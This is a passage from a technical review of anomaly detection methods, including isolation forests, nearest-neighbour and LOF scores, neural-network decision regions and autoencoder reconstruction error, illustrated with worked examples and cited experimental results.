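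Other variants choose the features or the cut values less randomly. Cortes compared the AUC of three versions on three datasets:

| How the forest chooses cuts | Satellite | Annthyroid | Pendigits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.718 | 0.827 | 0.957 |
| Favouring features with extreme values (high kurtosis) | 0.711 | 0.979 | 0.945 |
| Cut values that maximise an information gain | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.948 |

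Each change helped a lot on one dataset and made little difference on the other two. Changing the score instead of the cuts also has mixed results. In *Isolation forests* (2021), scoring the extended forest's inputs by data density instead of path length raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.85 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.96 to 0.94 on another.

Training only on normal data can also make anomalies harder to detect. Liu, Ting and Zhou reported in a later journal article that the forest works well even when the training sample contains no anomalies. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam disagree in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, because without anomalies in training, every leaf comes from a normal point. A slightly unusual normal input can then share a leaf with an anomaly far beyond it, and the forest cannot distinguish them. The forest also ignores any feature that never varies in training. If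 a feature is always zero in the training data, changing it to one million does not change an input's score.

Their own method also places cuts outside the range of the training values, typically up to one standard deviation beyond it. One side of such a cut is an empty leaf, and an input that lands there gets a short path. On 14 public datasets, with only normal data for training, the method outperformed both the isolation forest and a one-class version of the random forest.

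### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training point, or by its average distance to the k nearest. With k = 1 and a threshold r, the accepted region is the union of balls of radius r around the training points. With a larger k and the k-th nearest distance as the score, the region contains the points that lie in at least k of these balls. The region is bounded for any threshold, because every accepted input lies within r of a training point.

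In the six-point example, k = 2 and r = 2 give an accepted region of −2 to 2 and 8 to 12, so the detector rejects both 5 and 1,000. With k = 3, however, it scores the empty gap between the clusters as more normal than the training data. Each training point has only two neighbours in its own cluster, so the third neighbour of the point at 0 is 9 units away, while the third neighbour of an input at 5 is only 5 units away. Zheng and colleagues found that the isolation forest is less sensitive than k-NN to a single anomaly between clusters, but they consider it an advantage that the forest's result doesn't depend on a setting like k.

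A short k-NN distance means a high density, because if the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour has volume V, the density around the input is roughly k/(nV), where n is the number of training points. Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, use this relationship to set the threshold. They calculate the share of training points whose own k-NN distance is at least as large as the input's, and reject the input if that share is below the chosen false alarm rate. They prove that the accepted region approaches the density level set as the sample grows, provided the density is smooth and k is chosen suitably for the sample size. The detector searches the training data for every new input, so they also train a simpler model to imitate its scores.

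### Comparing local densities

A single distance threshold works poorly when some normal data are much sparser than the rest. Suppose one cluster has a point every 0.1 units and another has a point every 10 units. An input 1 unit outside the dense cluster is suspicious, but its nearest neighbour is only 1 unit away, while normal points in the sparse cluster are 10 units from theirs. A threshold that accepts the sparse cluster therefore accepts this input too.

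The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced in 2000, compares an input with its surroundings. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Detecting Structural Anomalies in European Regional Statistics* (2026) defines it as the average density of the input's k nearest neighbours divided by the input's own density. The calculation has three steps:

reach(x, q) = max(distance from x to q, distance from q to its own k-th neighbour)

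density(x) = 1/(average of reach(x, q) over the k nearest neighbours q of x)

LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours)/density(x)

The maximum in the first step prevents very small distances from making the density estimate unstable. A LOF near 1 means that the input is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours. With k = 1, an input 1 unit outside the dense cluster has a density of 1 and its neighbour a density of 10, so the input's LOF is 10. An input 10 units beyond the edge of the sparse cluster has the same density as its neighbour, so its LOF is 1.

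LOF also gives a closed region. As an input moves away from the training data, its density falls towards zero while the densities of the training points stay fixed, so the ratio grows without limit. But the boundary is looser around sparse data. With a threshold of 1.5, the classifier in this example accepts inputs up to 15 units beyond the sparse cluster but only 0.15 units beyond the dense one. This is useful if the sparse cluster is normal data, but harmful if it consists of a few stray anomalies.

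The table shows all three scores for the six-point example. For the training points, the neighbours exclude the point itself.

| Input | Isolation forest score | Distance to 2nd neighbour | LOF, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training point) | 0.48 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 (training point) | 0.52 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −1 (training point) | 0.55 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 990 | 577 |

In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) compared these detectors with their new method on artificial data. RIFT links the training points into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them all. For each input, it divides the length of every link by the distance from the input to the link's farther end, and adds up the results. A low sum marks the input as an anomaly. With a single feature, the sum for a training point equals the expected path length in Zheng and colleagues' formula.

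In one dataset, anomalies formed a ring around the denser of two normal clouds. In another, they formed a single tight cluster. The table gives the AUC:

| Detector | Uneven density | Tight cluster of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| k-NN | 0.846 | 0.002 |
| LOF | 1.000 | 0.365 |
| RIFT | 0.982 | 0.993 |

The k-NN and LOF results in the last column depend on the anomalies having been included in the training data. Points in a tight cluster of anomalies are one another's nearest neighbours, so their distances are short. A detector trained only on normal data would not have this problem, since the anomalies would be far from every training point.

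RIFT closes the region that the isolation forest can leave open. In the version that scores new inputs, the sum is at most 1 + L/D, where L is the total length of the links and D is the distance to the nearest training point. The sum falls towards 1 as the input moves away, so any threshold above 1 gives a closed region. However, RIFT can still score an input in a gap as more normal than one beside a training point. For a tree built on the six example points, an input in the gap at 5 has a sum of 3.73, while an input right beside the training point at −1 has a sum of 3.47. On real datasets, RIFT's average AUC was about the same as the isolation forest's, but its AUC varied much less between runs.

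### Many dimensions

k-NN distances have the same weakness as the Gaussian kernel. When the data has many features, a large shift in one is hidden by ordinary variation in the others. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* calls this masking. It also affects LOF, which calculates densities from the same distances.

The accepted region also becomes very loose. Suppose there are 1,000 training points with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features. A new normal input is then about 42 units from its nearest training point, so with k = 1 the threshold must be around 42 or higher to accept most new normal inputs. Doubling every feature of a training point moves it only about 32 units, so the detector would accept the new point even though it is twice as far from the centre as normal data. With k = 2 the detector would reject it, because the second-nearest training point is more than 60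 units away.

An isolation forest does not use distances, but it can easily miss the feature that reveals an anomaly. With 1,000 features and at most eight cuts per path, a path has less than a 1% chance of including a cut on a particular feature. In a forest of 100 trees, fewer than one tree on average would test that feature for a given input. Liu, Ting and Zhou nevertheless report good results on data with many irrelevant features. Cortes notes that they also mention selecting features by kurtosis before building the forest. This would help if the training data contain anomalies that produce extreme values, but not if the training data are all normal. For images, engineers often apply k-NN to features from a pretrained network instead of to raw pixels.

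## Open and closed regions in neural networks

A k-NN detector has a closed accepted region because it stores the training data and accepts only inputs close to that data. A trained neural network stores weights instead of data points, so whether its region is closed depends on what its units output for inputs far from the training data.

### Three kinds of unit

A unit takes in several numbers and outputs one. Most units compute a weighted sum, z = w·x + b, and apply a fixed function to it. Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), and a sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The points where z = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A ReLU or sigmoid unit is active on one whole side of its hyperplane (a half-space), however far the input is from the hyperplane.

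A bump unit outputs exp(−z²/(2σ²)), which is 1 on the hyperplane and falls towards 0 on both sides, so the unit is active in a slab around the hyperplane. Lau and colleagues call such units semi-local because the slab is thin in one direction and infinite in all the others.

A radial unit outputs exp(−‖x − m‖²/(2σ²)), where m is a centre that training can move. The unit is active in a ball around m. Its formula is the Gaussian kernel of the one-class SVM, with m in place of a training point.

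### ReLU networks far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex pieces. Within a piece, the same units are active everywhere. Each active unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged and each inactive one outputs zero, so the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ray from the origin eventually enters one piece and stays there. A straight line never re-enters a convex piece it has left, so the ray can change pieces only a finite number of times.

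Suppose a network outputs a single number, f(x), and accepts an input when f(x) is zero or more. Far out along a ray, f changes at a constant rate. If f rises, inputs along the ray score as more normal the further they are from the data. The accepted region is closed only if f ends up below zero along every ray, wherever the ray starts.

A network with one input and one ReLU unit, f(x) = 1 − max(0, x), accepts every x below 1. Adding a second ReLU unit gives f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which accepts only the interval from −1 to 1. If the normal data lie between −1 and 1, both networks accept all of them, so normal data give no reason to prefer the closed region.

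The effect is easier to notice in a classifier with several known classes, where out-of-distribution detection often relies on the classifier's confidence. The network has one output per class, and its confidence in class k is exp(f_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all outputs. Suppose there are two outputs, which eventually become 2t + 1 and t + 3, where t is the distance along a ray. The confidence in the first class is then 1/(1 + exp(2 − t)), which is 50% at t = 2, 95% at t = 5 and 99.97% at t = 10. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to 100% along almost every ray, provided no two outputs have the same slope. Dividing all outputs by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the confidence still reaches the same level further along the ray.

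They also prove that a network built from radial units does the opposite. Its outputs all approach zero far from the training data, so it gives each of K classes a confidence of about 1/K.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network's units and adds an extra class whose output is designed to dominate those of the original classes far from the data. The proof covers any ReLU network with this extra class.

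These theorems concern inputs that can grow without limit, such as the number of bytes in a network flow. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. An open region can't extend infinitely far in the space of possible pixel values, but it still matters for images because it can cover a large part of that space.

### Closing a region takes width

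It takes at least three straight lines to enclose a region of a plane. Gori and Scarselli (1998) prove a similar limit for networks of sigmoid units in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* A network with no more hidden units than inputs can form only open boundaries. With more hidden units it can form closed ones, but checking whether a given network has done so is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They conclude that sigmoid networks are unsuitable for tasks that require reliable rejection.

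Adding layers is not enough to give a network bounded decision regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected part of every decision region is unbounded. The result covers ReLU units and units whose output always rises with the weighted sum of their inputs, such as sigmoids.

They tested the limit on two concentric spheres in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, with 10 million training points on each sphere. A network must enclose the inner sphere to separate the two perfectly. They trained networks with 1, 2 or 10 hidden layers, with every layer either as wide as the input or one unit wider, and repeated each combination 100 times. No network with layers as wide as the input separated the spheres perfectly. With one extra unit per layer, some networks did, but in 8 and 20 dimensions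 some combinations failed in all 100 attempts, so a network can have enough units to close a region and still not learn to do so.

In the same study, no such limit appeared on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Networks far narrower than the 784 input pixels classified every training image correctly, probably because telling digits apart doesn't require a closed region around any of them. High accuracy in ordinary classification is therefore not evidence that a network's regions are closed.

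Closed boundaries are also rare before training. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) looked for bounded pieces in the decision boundaries of randomly initialised ReLU networks and found at least one in 8.1% of networks with two inputs and 0.05% of those with four.

### Open-space risk

Open-space risk measures how much of a classifier's accepted region lies far from the training data. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines open space as the part of a large ball that lies farther than r from every known training point. The risk is the volume of accepted open space divided by the total accepted volume in the ball.

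Suppose normal data densely fill the interval from −1 to 1, and r = 0.5. Open space then lies below −1.5 and above 1.5. The table compares a closed region with an open one as the large ball, which is an interval in one dimension, grows.

| Accepted region | Risk within −10 to 10 | Risk within −1,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| everything below 1 | 0.77 | 0.998 |

The closed region's risk stays the same, while the open region's approaches 1. The value also depends on r, which the user must choose.

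Bendale and Boult prove that a classifier can reach zero open-space risk by summing functions that decrease with distance from the training data and applying a suitable threshold to the sum. The kernel sum of a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel has this form. However, Bendale and Boult warn that at this threshold the classifier may generalise poorly or not at all, like one that draws a tiny ball around each training point.

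The 1-vs-set machine, an earlier attempt to reduce open-space risk, adds a second, parallel boundary to an ordinary SVM, similar to that of the one-class slab SVM. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the slab between them is still infinite, so some of the risk remains.

### Closing numbers

Lau and colleagues ask how many slabs, or rules of some other kind, it takes to close a region. They define the closing number of a kind of rule as the smallest number of such rules whose intersection has a finite volume greater than zero. Their theorem gives the closing numbers for three kinds of rule in n dimensions:

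| Rule | Accepts | Closing number | Closed region in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | points near a centre | 1 | circle |
| Equality separator | points near a hyperplane | n | parallelogram |
| Half-space | points on one side of a hyperplane | n + 1 | triangle |

If the normal data form a round patch in the plane, a single radial rule encloses the patch in a circle. One equality separator covers it with a strip that runs to infinity at both ends, and the intersection with a second strip at an angle to the first is a parallelogram. One half-space covers half of the plane, including the patch. A second half-space reduces this region to a wedge, and a third can close the wedge into a triangle if it cuts off the open end.

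Lau and colleagues propose a rule called the equality separator, and a bump unit is its smooth version. One equality separator can solve the textbook XOR problem, which a single half-space cannot. The task is to pick out (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the four corners of a square. Of the four corners, only these two lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

With fewer than n slabs, some direction is parallel to all of them, and an input can move along it forever without leaving any slab. With n slabs, such a direction exists only if the weight vectors are linearly dependent, for instance when two are parallel. Randomly chosen weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so n slabs almost always enclose a region.

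To enclose a region, half-spaces must be arranged so that their boundaries surround it. If n + 1 half-spaces all contain the normal data but otherwise face in random directions, the chance that they enclose a region is 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 4 in two dimensions, about 1 in 1,000 in 10 dimensions and about 1 in 2 million in 21. Adding more half-spaces raises the chance, which reaches one half with 2n of them.

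A region enclosed by n slabs can still be very loose. Two strips of width 2 that cross at right angles enclose a square of area 4, but if they cross at an angle of 1 degree, they enclose a parallelogram about 229 units long with an area of about 229. Lau and colleagues note that the closing number concerns only whether the volume is finite, not whether it is small.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier accepts an input only if every rule does. A network instead compares a learned weighted sum of its units' outputs with a threshold. For example, a network might have two bump units, exp(−x₁²/2) and exp(−x₂²/2), with equal weights of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, both units must be active, so the accepted region is a closed patch around the origin. With a threshold of 0.5, one active unit is enough, so the accepted region is a cross that extends infinitely along both axes. A single radial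 unit gives a closed region with any threshold above zero.

### A ring of normal data

Lau and colleagues tested the three kinds of unit in networks trained with some labelled anomalies, so these networks are not strictly one-class classifiers. The test data included types of anomaly that were absent from the training data.

In the first experiment, normal points lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. The training anomalies lie on a circle of radius 2 and the test anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5. The training and test sets each have 75 normal points and 25 anomalies. A disc of radius 1.5 would classify the training data perfectly, but it would accept all the test anomalies, which lie inside it. A good boundary must be closed on the outside and also leave a hole in the middle, so the task tests tightness more than closure.

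An ordinary SVM with a Gaussian kernel had a test AUPR of 0.54. Lau and colleagues' appendix describes anomalies as the positive class, but it gives the score for guessing as 0.75, which is the share of normal points. The SVM's result also suggests that normal data were the positive class. A detector that ranks every test anomaly as more normal than every normal point has an AUPR of 0.54 if normal data are the positive class and 0.14 if anomalies are. The SVM therefore probably ranked all the test anomalies as more normal than the normal points, just as a detector would if it treated the centre of a disc as the most normal place.

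Among the usual baselines, the one-class SVM scored 0.83 on the test set, the isolation forest 0.86 and LOF 1.00. But LOF's training AUPR was only 0.84. Lau and colleagues had mixed the training anomalies into the data LOF uses to learn densities, because this improved the baselines' results. The training anomalies on the outer circle then have one another as neighbours, so LOF can rate them as fairly normal. The test anomalies lie in an empty area, so they stand out clearly. LOF therefore scored perfectly on the test set even though its boundary was wrong around the training anomalies. An equality separator with a Gaussian kernel also scored 1.00, and its boundary was closer to the true ring.

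The networks had two hidden layers of five units each. The table gives the mean test AUPR over 20 random initialisations for each combination of hidden units and output unit.

| Output unit | Leaky ReLU hidden units | Bump hidden units | Radial hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Equality | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Radial | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A leaky ReLU unit outputs a small multiple of z, instead of zero, when z is negative. Five half-spaces are more than the three needed to close a region in the plane, so a shortage of units does not explain the weak result in the first cell. Many of the results varied widely between initialisations, with standard deviations of up to 0.18.

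Even the networks with an AUPR of 1.00 would need a carefully chosen threshold. About half of those with radial hidden units and an equality output placed test anomalies more than eight times as far from the output hyperplane as normal data. But the output for these anomalies was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would classify them as normal.

### Attacks, thyroid disease and defects

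The second experiment used NSL-KDD, a public dataset of network connections. The training data contained normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. The test data added probes, in which an attacker scans for weaknesses, as well as attempts to gain higher privileges or remote access. The table gives the AUPR with attacks as the positive class. The one-class SVM and the isolation forest trained only on normal traffic.

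| Detector | Denial of service (seen) | Probe | Privilege | Access | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 | 0.569 |
| Half-space network | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 | 0.877 |
| Equality network | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 | 0.941 |
| Radial network | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.406 |
| One-class SVM | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.382 | 0.745 | 0.920 |
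| Isolation forest | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.438 | 0.957 |

The equality network did much better than the half-space network on access attacks and slightly worse on probes. The isolation forest had the highest overall score with no attacks in its training data, and the one-class SVM was far better than the other detectors at detecting privilege and access attacks. Training the networks on labelled attacks of one type therefore gave them no general advantage over the older methods.

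The third experiment used a medical dataset with 21 features. The networks trained on normal patients and patients with one thyroid condition, labelled hyperfunction. The test data added a second condition, labelled subnormal function.

| Network | Hyperfunction (seen) | Subnormal (unseen) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.907 | 0.459 | 0.615 |
| Equality | 0.934 | 0.596 | 0.726 |
| Radial | 0.030 | 0.082 | 0.103 |

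The last experiment used MVTec, which contains photographs of intact and defective products. Lau and colleagues passed about 300 training images of each product through DINOv2, a pretrained image network, which turned each image into 1,024 features. They trained a single output unit on these features, using normal images and one type of defect, and tested it on the other types. The equality unit had the highest or joint-highest AUPR for five of the six products, but it never led the half-space unit by more than 0.03. The gap was larger for some defects, such as faulty imprints on pills, where the half-space unit scored 0.47 and the equality unit 0.57. The radial unit scored between 0.78 and 0.91, but its AUPR on the training data was below 0.55, so it had not learned to separate even the training examples.

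### Closed but hard to train

Radial units are the easiest way to guarantee a closed region, but they did well only on the two-dimensional ring. Lau and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. Training adjusts a unit using the slope of its output, and a radial unit's output is almost flat far from its centre.

More features make this much worse. Suppose each feature is an independent standard Gaussian and a radial unit starts at the origin with σ = 1. The squared distance from the centre to a typical input is about n, so the unit's output is about exp(−n/2). That is 0.37 with two features and 0.00003 with 21. With 1,024 features, it rounds to zero in the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use. The slope contains the same factor, so training gets almost no signal about where to move the unit. A bump unit depends only on the weighted sum z, which suitable starting weights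 can keep near 1 for any number of features. Its typical output then stays around 0.6.

The failure therefore comes from training rather than from closed regions. The one-class SVM also adds up radial functions, and it did well on NSL-KDD. It places the functions on the training points, so it does not have to search for centres, and it makes them wider when there are more features. Its optimisation problem is also convex. Radial units also reached an overall AUPR of 0.85 on NSL-KDD in Deep SAD, a method that uses known anomalies and first trains the network as an autoencoder.

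The equality units' advantage over half-spaces is harder to attribute to closure. The NSL-KDD networks had 60 hidden units, about half the number of inputs, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that both the half-space and the equality networks left more than half of the dimensions open. On MVTec, a single equality unit accepts one slab, but closing a region in that space takes 1,024 slabs. The thyroid networks had 200 hidden units for 21 features, so many that even half-spaces facing in random directions would almost certainly enclose a region. A more likely explanation is that an equality unit rejects inputs too far to either side of its hyperplane, while a half-space rejects them on only one side.

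### From features back to inputs

In the MVTec experiment, the radial unit's region was closed in the space of DINOv2 features. In use, the important region is the set of images whose features fall inside it. A closed region in feature space guarantees a closed region in input space only if inputs that are far enough away always have features outside the region, and many networks do not have this property.

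A network with radial hidden units can accept an open region of inputs even when its output unit accepts a closed region of feature values. Far from all the centres, every hidden unit outputs nearly zero, so all distant inputs have almost the same features. With a single hidden unit, h = exp(−x²/2), an output unit that accepts values of h between 0.7 and 1.3 makes the network accept inputs between about −0.84 and 0.84, which is a closed region. If the output unit instead accepts values between −0.05 and 0.45, the network accepts every input below about −1.26 or above about 1.26, which is an open region.

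Discarding dimensions has a similar effect. If the features include x₁ but not x₂, a closed interval of x₁ corresponds to an infinite strip in the original plane. Bendale and Boult prove that limiting open-space risk in linearly transformed features also limits it in the original space, but only for inputs within a ball of fixed radius. Each dropped dimension multiplies their bound on the accepted volume by twice that radius, so with a radius of 10, dropping three dimensions multiplies the bound by 8,000.

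A ReLU layer can lose information even when it has more units than inputs. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) studies which inputs share exactly the same features. Each active unit gives one equation for the input, because it fixes the value of a weighted sum. An inactive unit only restricts the input to a half-space, where its sum is zero or below. If there are too few equations to determine the input, the set of matching inputs is bounded only if the half-spaces enclose it in the remaining dimensions.

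In a test on MNIST with a first layer of 3,500 ReLU units, the set of matching inputs was unbounded for every test image that activated fewer than 723 units. Each of these images left more than 2,700 units inactive, easily enough to enclose the set if their half-spaces had faced in random directions. The learned half-spaces must have been much less evenly arranged.

In a smaller network, whose first layer had 100 ReLU units, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6 and, separately, until it looked like a 4. All three images had identical features in the first layer, and therefore in every later layer. A detector that uses any of these features must give all three the same anomaly score, however tight its boundary is.

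## Reconstruction scores and distant inputs they accept

A reconstruction detector compresses each input into a few numbers, rebuilds the input from them, and uses the error as the anomaly score. Scores computed from features alone cannot distinguish inputs with identical features, such as Behrmann and colleagues' altered images of a 3. Reconstruction error avoids this weakness because a network that rebuilt images from those features would produce the same output for all of them, and that output could exactly match at most one.

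The usual score is the squared error, where x̂ is the rebuilt input:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Reconstruction-based detection assumes that a model trained to rebuild normal data will rebuild anomalies badly. Training lowers the error on normal data but does nothing to raise it on other inputs.

### Principal component analysis

The simplest version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean of the training data and finds the d directions in which the data vary most. An input's code is its coordinates along these directions. Rebuilding the input from its code loses everything that lies in the other directions.

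Suppose normal points are spread evenly along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the program keeps one component. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the component runs along the diagonal.

| Input | Code | Rebuilt input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | −0.42 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (1,000, 1,000) | 1,413.5 | (1,000, 1,000) | 0 |

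The score depends only on a point's distance from the diagonal line, so moving along the line doesn't change it. With a threshold of 0.02, the accepted region is a strip that reaches 0.14 units to either side of the line and extends infinitely in both directions. Training on more normal data from the same diagonal would not make the strip finite.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove the general result in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, following a 1988 paper by Bourlard and Kamp. Each centred input is a row vector x, and the d columns of the matrix V are the retained directions. These directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. The code is xV and the rebuilt input is xVVᵀ.

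Any point in the retained subspace has the form a = cVᵀ for some code c. Rebuilding it gives

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero, whatever the size of c.

It remains to show that such a point can be far from all the normal data. Take a training point x_i, project it onto the subspace, and move the projection by cVᵀ to get a = x_iVVᵀ + cVᵀ. The step from x_i to its projection is perpendicular to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

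‖x_i − a‖² = ‖x_i − x_iVVᵀ‖² + ‖c‖²

The distance is at least ‖c‖, which can be arbitrarily large. Bouman and Heskes start from a training point whose projection lies on the outer edge of the data and move outwards, so the new point gets further from all the training points. With n features, the accepted region is therefore unbounded along all d retained directions and bounded only in the other n − d.

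### From PCA to autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces the two projections with neural networks. An encoder turns the input into a short code, often called the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck.

An autoencoder with only linear units has the same flaw as PCA. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a fully trained linear autoencoder has encoder weights VC and decoder weights C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. Their product is VVᵀ, so the network gives the same reconstruction as PCA for every input. Adding linear layers doesn't change this, and bias terms only replace the step of subtracting the mean.

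Nonlinear units can also leave the accepted region unbounded. For the same points on the diagonal, an encoder could compute h = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and a decoder could output (h/2, h/2). This network rebuilds all the normal points perfectly, but also (1,000, 1,000). It rebuilds (−5, −5) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 50, so the ReLU unit bounds the accepted strip only at the negative end.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data to see whether this happens in practice. They drew 100 points from a single Gaussian cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, and 100 from a noisy banana-shaped curve. Most of the networks had hidden layers of five, one and five units. For the banana they also tried a larger network with layers of 100, 20, one, 20 and 100 units. They then mapped where the mean squared error was below 0.1.

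With ReLU units and a single cluster, the map showed an area well outside the data where reconstruction was near-perfect and the error was lower than in much of the normal region. With the banana-shaped data, such areas were even larger, and the bigger network had them too. Far from the data, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, so it can behave like PCA there. But the encoder and decoder usually don't match perfectly, so the error may eventually grow with distance.

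A sigmoid network fitted the single cluster well, and its low-error area stopped near the outermost points. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a decoder with a sigmoid hidden layer can produce only a bounded range of outputs. The error therefore grows without limit as the input moves away from that range, so the accepted region is closed for any threshold, though it can still be loose. With two clusters, the sigmoid network had a band across the gap between them where the error was lower than for many normal points.

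Sigmoids level off, and this explains the difference better than smoothness, which is the explanation Bouman and Heskes give (a ReLU has a kink and a sigmoid does not). A softplus unit, log(1 + exp(z)), is as smooth as a sigmoid but approaches z for large z, so a softplus network can extrapolate just as a ReLU network does.

### An anomaly made by the decoder

Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a bottleneck of only two numbers. To look for anomalies that it would accept, they laid a grid over the possible codes, decoded each code into an image, and ran that image through the autoencoder. The code (−4.2, −5.2), which lies outside the range of normal codes, produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. (These must be sums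 over the 784 pixels, because the mean squared error of pixels between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.)

A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, had a similar gap between the two classes. The image constructed in that gap was a blend of both digits, and its reconstruction error was 0.022, while the lowest error for normal data was 1.61. In another low-error area with little training data, the decoded image was a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would probably want to accept.

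The comparison with normal digits overstates the problem somewhat. Two numbers cannot describe every detail of real handwriting, so all real digits have a sizeable error. A decoded image contains only details that the decoder can produce, so its error can be close to zero. The experiment proves that the network accepts some images it should reject, but not that such images are common.

Bouman and Heskes report that whether the failure occurs depends on the random seed and on which digits count as normal. In some runs, a low-error region vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. They worry that a user who has only normal data can't tell whether a particular network has the problem. They recommend searching for accepted anomalies as a check.

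*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. Its AUC was 0.866, and a version with nine numbers in the bottleneck reached 0.893. Reconstruction error can therefore rank most real anomalies correctly even when the network design is prone to such holes.

### Why networks rebuild anomalies

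Extrapolation explains the distant points in two dimensions, but researchers have proposed other causes for failures on images.

In the identity shortcut, which You and colleagues described in 2022, a network can achieve a low training error by copying its input to its output, so it rebuilds anomalies just as well. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, object that a small bottleneck makes this impossible. They prove that a linear layer that compresses D numbers into d, followed by another that expands them back to D, cannot copy every input when d is less than D/2. Any d below D is enough, because the product of the two weight matrices has rank at most d, while the identity matrix has rank D.

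Ruling out a perfect copy does not stop a network from rebuilding the particular anomalies that matter. Cai and colleagues argue that the code should hold just enough information to describe normal images, since any spare capacity can describe a lesion. They varied the size of the code on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans, and measured the AUC:

| Numbers in the code | RSNA (chest) | VinDr-CXR (chest) | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 (brain) |
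|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code of four numbers is best for the chest X-rays but scores 0.16 lower than a code of 32 on the Brain Tumor set. Cai and colleagues identified the best sizes using labelled anomalies, which a one-class user does not have.

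The identity shortcut remains a concern for larger models. *BoRAD* (2026) describes how a network with excess capacity can learn to nearly copy its input, and argues that compression alone does not remove shortcuts. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) adds noise to a low-rank bottleneck to prevent copying when one detector must accept several classes of image. According to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), large language models used to rebuild data are also susceptible because they have so many parameters. The paper's method predicts data from earlier data, so the model never receives the answer as input. These findings are compatible with Cai and colleagues' proof, since a model that must rebuild many kinds of normal data probably needs more capacity than a tiny bottleneck allows.

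Another explanation is interpolation between clusters. Suppose normal inputs have the form (t, 0, 0) or (0, t, 0), which are two lines in three-dimensional space. A linear network that rebuilds both lines must also rebuild every sum of their points, so it gives (5, 5, 0) an error of zero even though that input is on neither line. The input (0, 0, 5) has a large error. Yamaç and colleagues call the plane containing both lines their join, and prove that only a nonlinear network can rebuild the two lines without rebuilding the rest of the plane. However, ordinary training does not require a nonlinear network to do this.

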